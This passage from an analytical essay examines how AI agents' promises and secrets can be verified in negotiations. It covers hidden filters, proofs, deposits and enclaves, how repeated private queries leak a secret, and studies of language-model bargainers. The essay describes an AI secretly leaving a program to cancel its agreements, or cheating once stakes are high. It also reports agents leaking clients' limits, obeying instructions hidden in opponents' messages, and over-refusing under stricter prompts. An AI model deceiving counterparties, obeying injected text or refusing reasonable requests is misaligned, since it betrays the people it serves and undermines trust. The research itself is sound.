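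The original documentation listed three ways to weaken an answer: adding steering vectors, fine-tuning a small set of parameters, and modifying the prompt. Steering vectors are numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Steering and fine-tuning both change the computation, so the owner could not have produced a valid proof of inference for the original model. Modifying the prompt leaves the weights and the computation unchanged, so a proof would expose it only if the user could see the whole prompt, and commercial services often add hidden instructions.

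Random checks would also have been slow. If a system alters 0.03% of its replies, an auditor has to check about 10,000 replies at random for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. An auditor who suspected a particular topic could find one much sooner by asking about it.

The open filters also affect performance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners without some of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a filter triggered a switch to an older model, which finished the task. A proof that the shared weights can score 88% would be correct, but a customer who bought access to Fable would get a system that scores lower.

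Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this case to argue that rules for training a model cannot guarantee how the finished product behaves. A company could apply a hidden filter to one political party, or even one person, and quickly remove it. Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed filters and publish "system specs" that cover both the model and everything around it. These promises give only weak protection, and Forethought expects outside verification to replace them later.

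A seller could use such a filter in a negotiation. Suppose the seller has proved that its model refuses every offer below 30. It could then add a program that changes the buyer's offer of 20 to 40 before the model reads it. The model would accept, and the seller would sell for 20 while still using the exact weights it committed to.

### Other ways for the owner to act

Even if the whole agent stays the same, its owner may have other agents. A seller's agent can refuse an offer of 20 while the seller accepts it by telephone. A country can let inspectors examine every declared warhead while hiding others in a tunnel. Testing the declared warheads won't reveal the hidden ones, just as a proof about one training run doesn't rule out a second.

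*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a subtler version of this problem. An AI could rebuild itself so that others can understand it completely, but first change something in its surroundings, for example by leaving behind another program set to cancel any agreement a week later. The rebuilt AI could then honestly promise to cooperate, and might not know about the other program.

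### Which facts survive a replacement

An owner that has proved its model can solve a certain set of problems keeps that ability after building a second model, as long as it still has the first model's weights and the hardware to run them. But a claim that the owner *cannot* do something, even if proved, can become false when the owner adds a single model.

| Fact at the time of the proof | What could make it false or irrelevant later |
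|---|---|
| The owner has a model that can answer at least 800 of these 1,000 questions | The owner loses the weights or the hardware to run them |
| The agent serving this customer can answer at least 800 | The owner switches to a cheaper model or adds a filter |
| The owner has no model that can break into a rival's computers | Further training, a new tool, or a model from elsewhere |
| The agent pursues a stated goal | New instructions, new weights, or another agent |
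| The agent refuses any price below 37 | A new agent, or an owner who accepts the price directly |
| The seller paid at least 30 for the goods | Nothing, but the seller may still accept less |

The first two rows matter to different people. A rival deciding whether to fight the owner needs to know the best the owner can do. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country 2 does not become weaker by also raising a weak army, and it has no reason to send the weak army into battle. A customer needs to know which model is doing the work, because the owner can save money by using a worse one. A proved score is therefore much more useful to a cautious rival than to a customer, unless the customer can also check which model did the work.

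An agent's maximum ability, goal and reservation value all depend on what its owner will do later. For example, the seller's program that refuses every offer below 45 persuades the buyer only if the seller cannot replace it. The owner therefore has to prove the fact about the agent and also commit to keep using that agent.

### Binding the agent's messages

The seller can attach a proof to every message. If the commitment covers the instructions, memory and filters as well as the weights, each proof can show that the complete system produced the message from what the buyer actually sent. This prevents the seller from changing the buyer's offer from 20 to 40 before it reaches the model. Each proof takes about a minute with FlashProve, which would have to be extended to cover the filters.

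Committing to the instructions also makes them harder to change. If the seller finds a mistake in them during a negotiation, it has to make a new commitment, and the buyer may suspect that the correction is really a change of mind. The parties could allow updates between negotiations but not during them.

These proofs cover only what the agent writes. To constrain what happens next, the parties can agree that a contract is valid only with a signature from a particular key and a proof that the committed system approved the terms. The owner can then keep the key, because a signature without the proof doesn't make a contract valid. If checking a proof for every contract is too slow, a sealed processor can instead hold the key and sign only what the committed system approves, but then the owner must never have a copy.

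A rule like this can close the gap in the robots' game if the button responds only to an output with a valid proof. This is practical when the action is digital, such as a payment. A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that an agent might use a blockchain to bind itself to one neural network. A program on the blockchain could hold the buyer's money and release it only when the seller's proof arrives. This kind of arrangement would not stop the owner of an army from giving its soldiers a different order.

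The owner also gives up the power to correct its agent. If a storm destroys the seller's stock, an agent without that information may still sign a binding sale. An expiry date limits the harm, as does a rule that lets the owner stop the agent but not sign in its place.

### Deposits that the owner can lose

A deposit doesn't prevent the owner from breaking its promise, but the owner loses money if it does. Suppose the seller promises not to sell below 45 and leaves 40 with a third party, which keeps the money if the seller breaks the promise. By selling at a lower price, the seller could gain at most 44 − 37 = 7 if its floor is 37, or 44 − 10 = 34 if its floor is 10, and both are less than the 40 it would lose.

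But someone has to notice the sale, and the only witness is the buyer, who wants the lower price. The buyer and seller could record a sale at 45 and arrange a secret refund of 5, so the third party would never learn that the real price was 40. Deposits work better when breaking the promise hurts the person who can detect it. A customer who paid for a strong model has good reason to report a weak one, and if every reply must come with a proof, a missing or invalid proof can count as the breach.

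The deposit also has to be larger than anything the owner could gain. That is easy to arrange for a bag of rice but much harder for a promise not to build a dangerous model, because a country that expects to win a war with the model may not care about the money.

Promises like the seller's can also prevent good deals. If the buyer's ceiling is 42 and the seller's floor is 37, both would gain from a sale at 40, but the seller has bound itself to refuse. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the more serious example of automatic systems for nuclear retaliation. These make a threat easier to believe, but unusual weather and other unforeseen details have led to mistaken near-launches. A simple rule is easy for others to check, but it doesn't account for circumstances its designers didn't think of.

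### Keeping the agent out of its owner's hands

An enclave can cover more of the system than a proof of inference can. It can run the model together with its instructions, memory and filters, and sign a report of exactly which programs are running. The buyer has to check the report again whenever the enclave restarts, and the owner has to show the buyer a new one to change a filter. The enclave also depends on hardware that attackers have broken, and the owner can still turn the machine off and use a different agent.

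A neutral company could hold the agent instead, with orders not to change it before a certain date. Like the guard on the reference warhead, this protection must start before the test and continue until the agent has finished its work, because someone could swap the file in a few minutes. The owner has to trust the company with the weights or put them in an enclave there, and it needs the company's help to correct a mistake. The other side has to trust the company to refuse improper requests from a paying customer.

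*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a more ambitious third party, an AI much more capable than the agents it judges. It would examine their history and behaviour and report whether they were likely to keep their promises. Such a judge could consider circumstances that a fixed rule would miss. But it would have to keep improving as the agents did, and it might cost more to run than the agents could gain from trusting each other.

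Relying on reputation takes fewer resources and doesn't restrict the owner at all. An owner that wants to make more deals has a reason to keep its promises, as long as others can tell that its new agent and its old one belong to the same owner. This incentive is weakest in the deals with the highest stakes, because an AI might behave well in a hundred small deals and then cheat in one large enough that it no longer needs anybody's trust.

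For a reservation value, it is often simpler to bind the goods instead of the agent. The seller could put the rice in a warehouse with irrevocable orders not to release it before Friday for less than 45. Even if the seller then replaces its agent, the buyer still has to pay 45 to get that rice before Friday. The seller loses the chance to accept 40 in the meantime, and it could still secretly give the buyer a refund. This doesn't work for a maximum ability, because an owner can't lock up its ability to train another model in the same way.

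## Repeated private queries and the gradual loss of a secret

Cryptography can hide everything about a secret except the answers that its owner agrees to give, but those answers can together reveal the secret. A seller that keeps the same agent and the same floor of 37 can still gradually reveal that floor by answering repeated yes-or-no questions.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's floor is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 63, and the seller thinks the same about the buyer's ceiling. Picking out one of 64 numbers takes six yes-or-no questions, so each secret contains log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information.

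The two sides now run one honest comparison, with the buyer's ceiling at 52 and the seller's floor at 37, and learn that a deal is possible. The buyer can rule out floors above 52, which leaves 53 of the 64 possible values, so the buyer has learned log₂(64/53) = 0.27 bits. The seller can rule out ceilings below 37, which leaves 27, so the seller has learned log₂(64/27) = 1.25 bits.

If the answer had been no, the buyer would have learned 2.54 bits, because the floor would have had to be one of the 11 numbers from 53 to 63. But that answer was unlikely. Averaged over both answers, weighted by their probability, the buyer learns 0.66 bits from the comparison. A yes-or-no question can reveal at most 1 bit on average, and it reveals that much only if both answers are equally likely.

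Two answers together can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. Suppose the seller proves to one customer that its floor is at least 30, which reveals 0.91 bits, and to another that its floor is at most 40, which reveals 0.64 bits. If the customers share these facts, they narrow the floor to 11 possible values and learn 2.54 bits in total, even though both proofs were perfectly zero-knowledge.

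### Finding the floor with six false ceilings

A buyer learns faster if it enters false ceilings that split the remaining floors in half.

| Ceiling entered | Is a deal possible? | Floors still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | No | 32 to 63 |
| 47 | Yes | 32 to 47 |
| 39 | Yes | 32 to 39 |
| 35 | No | 36 to 39 |
| 37 | Yes | 36 or 37 |
| 36 | No | 37 |

Each answer reveals exactly 1 bit, so six comparisons reveal the whole secret. Widening the range of prices adds little protection, because each doubling requires only one more comparison.

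The search is more reliable if the seller has to prove that every answer comes from its committed floor, because the buyer can then trust all six answers. Without these proofs, the seller could spoil the search with a single lie. If it had answered yes to 31 and told the truth after that, the buyer would have concluded that the floor was 31.

A seller that sees the answers can notice the search. It entered 37 both times, so a no followed by a yes means the buyer has changed its ceiling. The seller can then refuse further queries, but the buyer already knows the floor is between 32 and 47.

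Commitments prevent this within one bargain. Each side commits to a single number before the first comparison and proves that every comparison uses it. Repeating the test then gives the same answer, so the buyer never learns more than 0.27 bits. But the buyer can commit to a different ceiling in the next bargain, and the seller can't call this cheating, because a buyer's real ceiling can change too.

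Six colluding buyers can also share the search, each committing to one of the ceilings in the table. Yao proved that people who collude within one computation learn only what its answer and their own numbers imply, but six separate comparisons give them six answers. The seller could stop buyers from choosing ceilings based on earlier answers by making all of them commit before it answers anyone. Six ceilings would then only divide the possible floors into seven bands of nine or ten, and the group would need 63 buyers to be sure of finding the exact floor.

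### Rebuilding a long list from rough answers

A much larger secret can leak in the same way. Suppose a seller's model has taken a 1,000-question test. The seller hides which questions the model got wrong, because they would show rivals where it is weak, but will prove the model's score on any set of questions a customer chooses. If the model scores 800 on the whole test and 799 without question 17, it must have answered question 17 correctly. A customer who repeats this for every question learns which ones the model got wrong.

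Giving only rough scores may not protect the secret. Suppose an attacker has a score for every selection of questions, each within 10 of the truth, and finds a list of right and wrong answers that fits them all to within 10. One selection contains the questions that the model got right but the list marks as wrong. Its true score is the number of questions in it, and its score according to the list is 0. Both are within 10 of the score the seller gave, so the selection contains at most 20 questions. By the same argument, the list marks at most 20 questions as right that the model got wrong. The list therefore has at most 40 errors, so on a 1,000-question test it is at least 96% correct.

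This argument assumes that the attacker has a score for each of the 2<sup>1000</sup> possible selections. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a manageable number of random selections is enough, provided the errors are small compared with the square root of the list's length, about 32 here. Later researchers showed that a similar attack can work even if almost 24% of the answers are nonsense. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's general rule that giving "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroys privacy.

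### When a refusal is an answer

The seller could keep a record of its answers and refuse any question that would reveal too much, which computer scientists call query auditing. But if the decision to refuse depends on the secret, the refusal itself can leak information.

Suppose the buyer has narrowed the floor to the eight numbers from 32 to 39, and the seller refuses to give any answer that would leave fewer than five. The buyer enters a ceiling of 36. If the floor were between 32 and 36, the seller would say yes, because five floors would remain. The floor is 37, so the true answer is no, which would leave only 37, 38 and 39. So the seller refuses, but a buyer that knows the rule can work out from the refusal that the floor is one of those three.

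Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim solved this problem by having the auditor decide whether to refuse using only the question and its earlier answers, without looking at the secret. The buyer could then have predicted any refusal, so it learns nothing from one. Lecture slides from UT Austin call such an auditor "simulatable". Zero-knowledge proofs use the same idea, since the verifier could have written out the whole record of the exchange itself.

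In the example, the seller would refuse whenever *either* answer would leave fewer than five possible floors. Any question that splits eight floors leaves four or fewer on one side, so the search stops at eight, with 3 of the 6 bits revealed. But the seller also turns away an honest buyer with a ceiling of 38, even though they could have made a deal.

### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from an answer by making the answer partly random. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, applies it to bargaining agents. The definition compares any two secrets that the observer should not be able to tell apart, say the floors *f* and *g*. For every set of possible outputs *S*, it requires

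Pr[output in *S* if the floor is *f*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[output in *S* if the floor is *g*] + *δ*.

A small *ε* means strong privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero.

Suppose the comparison gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. Any answer is then at most three times as likely under one floor as under another, so *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> = 3 and *ε* is about 1.10. Neither side should know whether the noise changed the answer, so the joint computation has to generate the noise. Yao showed that secure computation can also produce random results, such as a hand of cards that only its holder can see.

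Under the basic composition rule, the values of *ε* add up. Six noisy answers have a total *ε* of 6.6 and can change the odds between two floors by a factor of up to 3<sup>6</sup> = 729. The buyer's six-step search now succeeds only if all six answers are true, which happens 18% of the time. But if the noise is fresh each time, the buyer can ask each question 21 times and take the majority answer, finding the exact floor with a probability of about 96% after 126 questions. To keep the total factor for six answers to 3, each answer could be true only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

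For a long series of answers with very little leakage in each, an advanced composition rule gives a better limit. With *T* answers, Rani states it as

total *ε* ≤ √(2*T* ln(1/*δ*)) × *ε* + *Tε*².

For 100 answers with an *ε* of 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total *ε* of 10. The advanced rule gives about 6.3 if *δ* is one in a million.

Noise makes the bargainers miss some deals. If a quarter of the answers are false, the test wrongly rules out a deal in a quarter of the cases where one is possible. In the running example, the average loss is 15 × 1/4 = 3.75. The test also sends the two sides into pointless negotiations in a quarter of the cases where no deal is possible.

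They can lose less by adding noise to the gap between the two numbers before checking whether it is negative. With Laplace noise (a standard type) of average size 5, the test misses a deal with a gap of 15 only 2.5% of the time. It misses a deal with a gap of 2 about 34% of the time, but that deal is worth much less. If the floor is 3 above the ceiling, the test wrongly reports a possible deal 27% of the time. In return, the protection is weaker. One answer changes the odds between neighbouring floors by a factor of at most 1.2, but it can change the odds between floors 10 apart by a factor of up to 7.4.

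### What a series of offers reveals

An agent that answers no questions can still reveal a secret through its offers. In Rani's example, Alice's agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Because the increases are getting smaller, the insurer can guess where the offers will stop, even if a zero-knowledge proof protects the budget.

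Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three kinds of statistical model to estimate the buyer's budget from the offers. The estimates were off by no more than 5% of the range of possible budgets in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% of cases for always guessing the middle of the range. Adding random noise to the offers, most of it in the early rounds, reduced the models' success rate to between 33% and 40%. It also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and raised the average agreed price from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget. Rani counts the higher price as a gain, although it is worse for the buyer.

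The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With the settings used, the last of the three rounds alone has an *ε* of 20, which puts almost no limit on what an observer could learn, so the evidence for the method comes from the simulations. The simulated agents followed a fixed formula rather than being language models, and the observer only watched. Rani warns that someone who can follow the same agent through several negotiations may be able to infer the budget despite the noise.

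### Language models that state the secret

Agents built on language models often state the secret outright, before anyone needs to infer it. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models bargained for a client in conversations of up to ten turns. Depending on the model, the agent stated the client's limit in 2% to 80% of conversations. In one case, a broadband company had offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if the two sides could not agree on at least $145, and it got exactly $145.

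Liu's scripted opponent always exploits a limit that it hears, which makes the loss from revealing one easy to measure. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the gain available to a faithful negotiator, but captured nothing when it added one sentence stating its limit. Current language models exploit limits less effectively than this opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found them poor at exploiting a limit they knew, but the agents in that study had no memory of earlier bargains and so could not learn about an opponent over time.

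Telling agents to keep facts private only partly prevents leaks. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with such instructions in negotiations of up to ten rounds. GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of the private facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Most of the leaks were hints. GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0% of the facts in full, and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed 10.2%. Several models had leaked a substantial part by the second or third round.

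Outside negotiations, too, much of the leakage happens early. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied agents working together on business tasks. About 60% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns. Requests to confirm something drew out the secret in 26% of turns, compared with 1% to 3% for other kinds of message.

Longer conversations increase leakage in only some models. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen reasoning model leaked about 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn ones, while a Llama model stayed below 1% in both. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a more determined questioner, an automated attacker that adapts its questions as it goes. The attacker is less likely to succeed after several rounds, as the agent becomes more guarded, but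 some risk remains for dozens of turns.

The experiments show little sign of the gradual reconstruction that the theory predicts. Ogundoyin and Ikram pooled what both agents had seen in each of 172,949 pairs and never recovered a secret that neither agent had been told. But nobody in that test asked a planned series of questions about a number, which the six-step search depends on.

Attempts to make agents more discreet have often made them less useful. When Liu gave one model the stricter instructions introduced in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), it committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal dropped from 59% to 26%. That paper reports a similar trade-off between leaking and refusing reasonable requests.

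Leaving the final decision to a separate program is safer because the language model never needs access to the floor. It also makes a floor easier to prove. However, the other side could still get the model to query the program about six well-chosen prices and pass on the answers. In Liu's tests, the models followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of cases. The program therefore has to limit how many answers it gives, even to its own side's agent.

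### Holding back because of the next bargain

A party that expects others to use its answers against it later has a reason to answer falsely now. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after factory managers in planned economies who held back production because a good year would raise the next year's target. In 1988 Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed it for a seller who sells repeatedly to the same buyer and cannot promise to keep future prices low.

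Suppose a buyer needs the same goods every week for ten weeks. The seller believes that the buyer's ceiling is either 40 or 52, and in the first week it asks for 51. A buyer with a ceiling of 52 would accept if this were their only deal, because it would gain 1. But accepting would reveal that its ceiling is 52, and the seller could charge 52 for the other nine weeks. If a refusal would convince the seller that the ceiling is 40, the buyer does better to refuse, pay 40 from then on and gain 9 × 12 = 108. Even free goods in the first week would be worth only 52 to the buyer, so no price that week could persuade it to reveal its ceiling.

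The same buyer would enter 40 in a private comparison, however secure the protocol. If the seller's floor were 45, the test would show that no deal was possible, and the two would lose a gain of 7 every week. A one-time comparison gives the buyer much less reason to understate its value, because it reveals so little.

Dealing with many people can weaken the effect. In the model in *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), if a principal, such as an employer, breaks its promise to someone who has revealed private information, nobody it deals with afterwards will reveal theirs. The principal keeps its promises to avoid losing this information, which makes people more willing to reveal it. For AI agents, this would require other agents to hear about the broken promise and to recognise the agent that broke it, even if it returned under a new name.

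### Limiting what a series of answers can reveal

A seller can limit the number of answers it gives about one floor. After two yes-or-no answers, even the best questioner still has 16 of the 64 possible floors left on average. The limit has to cover all customers together, because three colluding buyers with two questions each could complete the six-step search. But a rival could then use up all the questions and leave none for real customers, so the seller may need to charge for each question.

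The seller can also make false ceilings expensive by requiring the buyer to purchase at the ceiling it entered whenever the answer is yes. In the six-step search, the buyer would have had to pay 47 after its second question. The seller must still limit the number of questions, because a buyer with unlimited attempts could start at 0 and go up by 1 each time until it bought the goods for exactly 37 and took the whole gain.

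A fixed menu of questions limits what buyers can learn, even if any number of them collude. Suppose the seller compares its floor only with 15, 31 and 47. No matter how many customers ask, or how often, they can learn only that the floor lies between 32 and 47, which is 2 bits of information. The seller might as well prove this once and publish the proof. But the answers are coarse, so a buyer with a ceiling of 40 learns only that a deal might be possible. For the 1,000-question test, the menu could be the overall score and a few broad categories that don't overlap, so that customers couldn't compare selections that differ by a single question.

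The two sides can also replace a series of offers and comparisons with one joint computation that announces only the final result. How much this leaks depends on the rule for setting the price. If the computation announces the average of the two limits, the buyer learns all 6 bits. If it instead picks a random price that both sides would accept, a result of 44 gives the buyer only about 0.7 bits, even though some floors make that price more likely than others.

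Repetition weakens this protection too. If the two sides trade every week with the same limits, the random prices will eventually cover the range from 37 to 52, and the lowest price so far will approach the floor. After ten deals, there is a 74% chance that at least one was at 37 or 38.

Old answers become less useful if the secret changes. A seller whose costs change completely every week can answer one comparison a week indefinitely, because the buyer cannot combine the answers. But if the floor moves by at most 2 in a week, a buyer who knew it was 37 has only five possibilities the next week, so 2.3 of the 6 bits are secret again. Prices change often enough for this to help, but a model's weaknesses last as long as its owner keeps using the same weights, and replacing those may mean training a new model.
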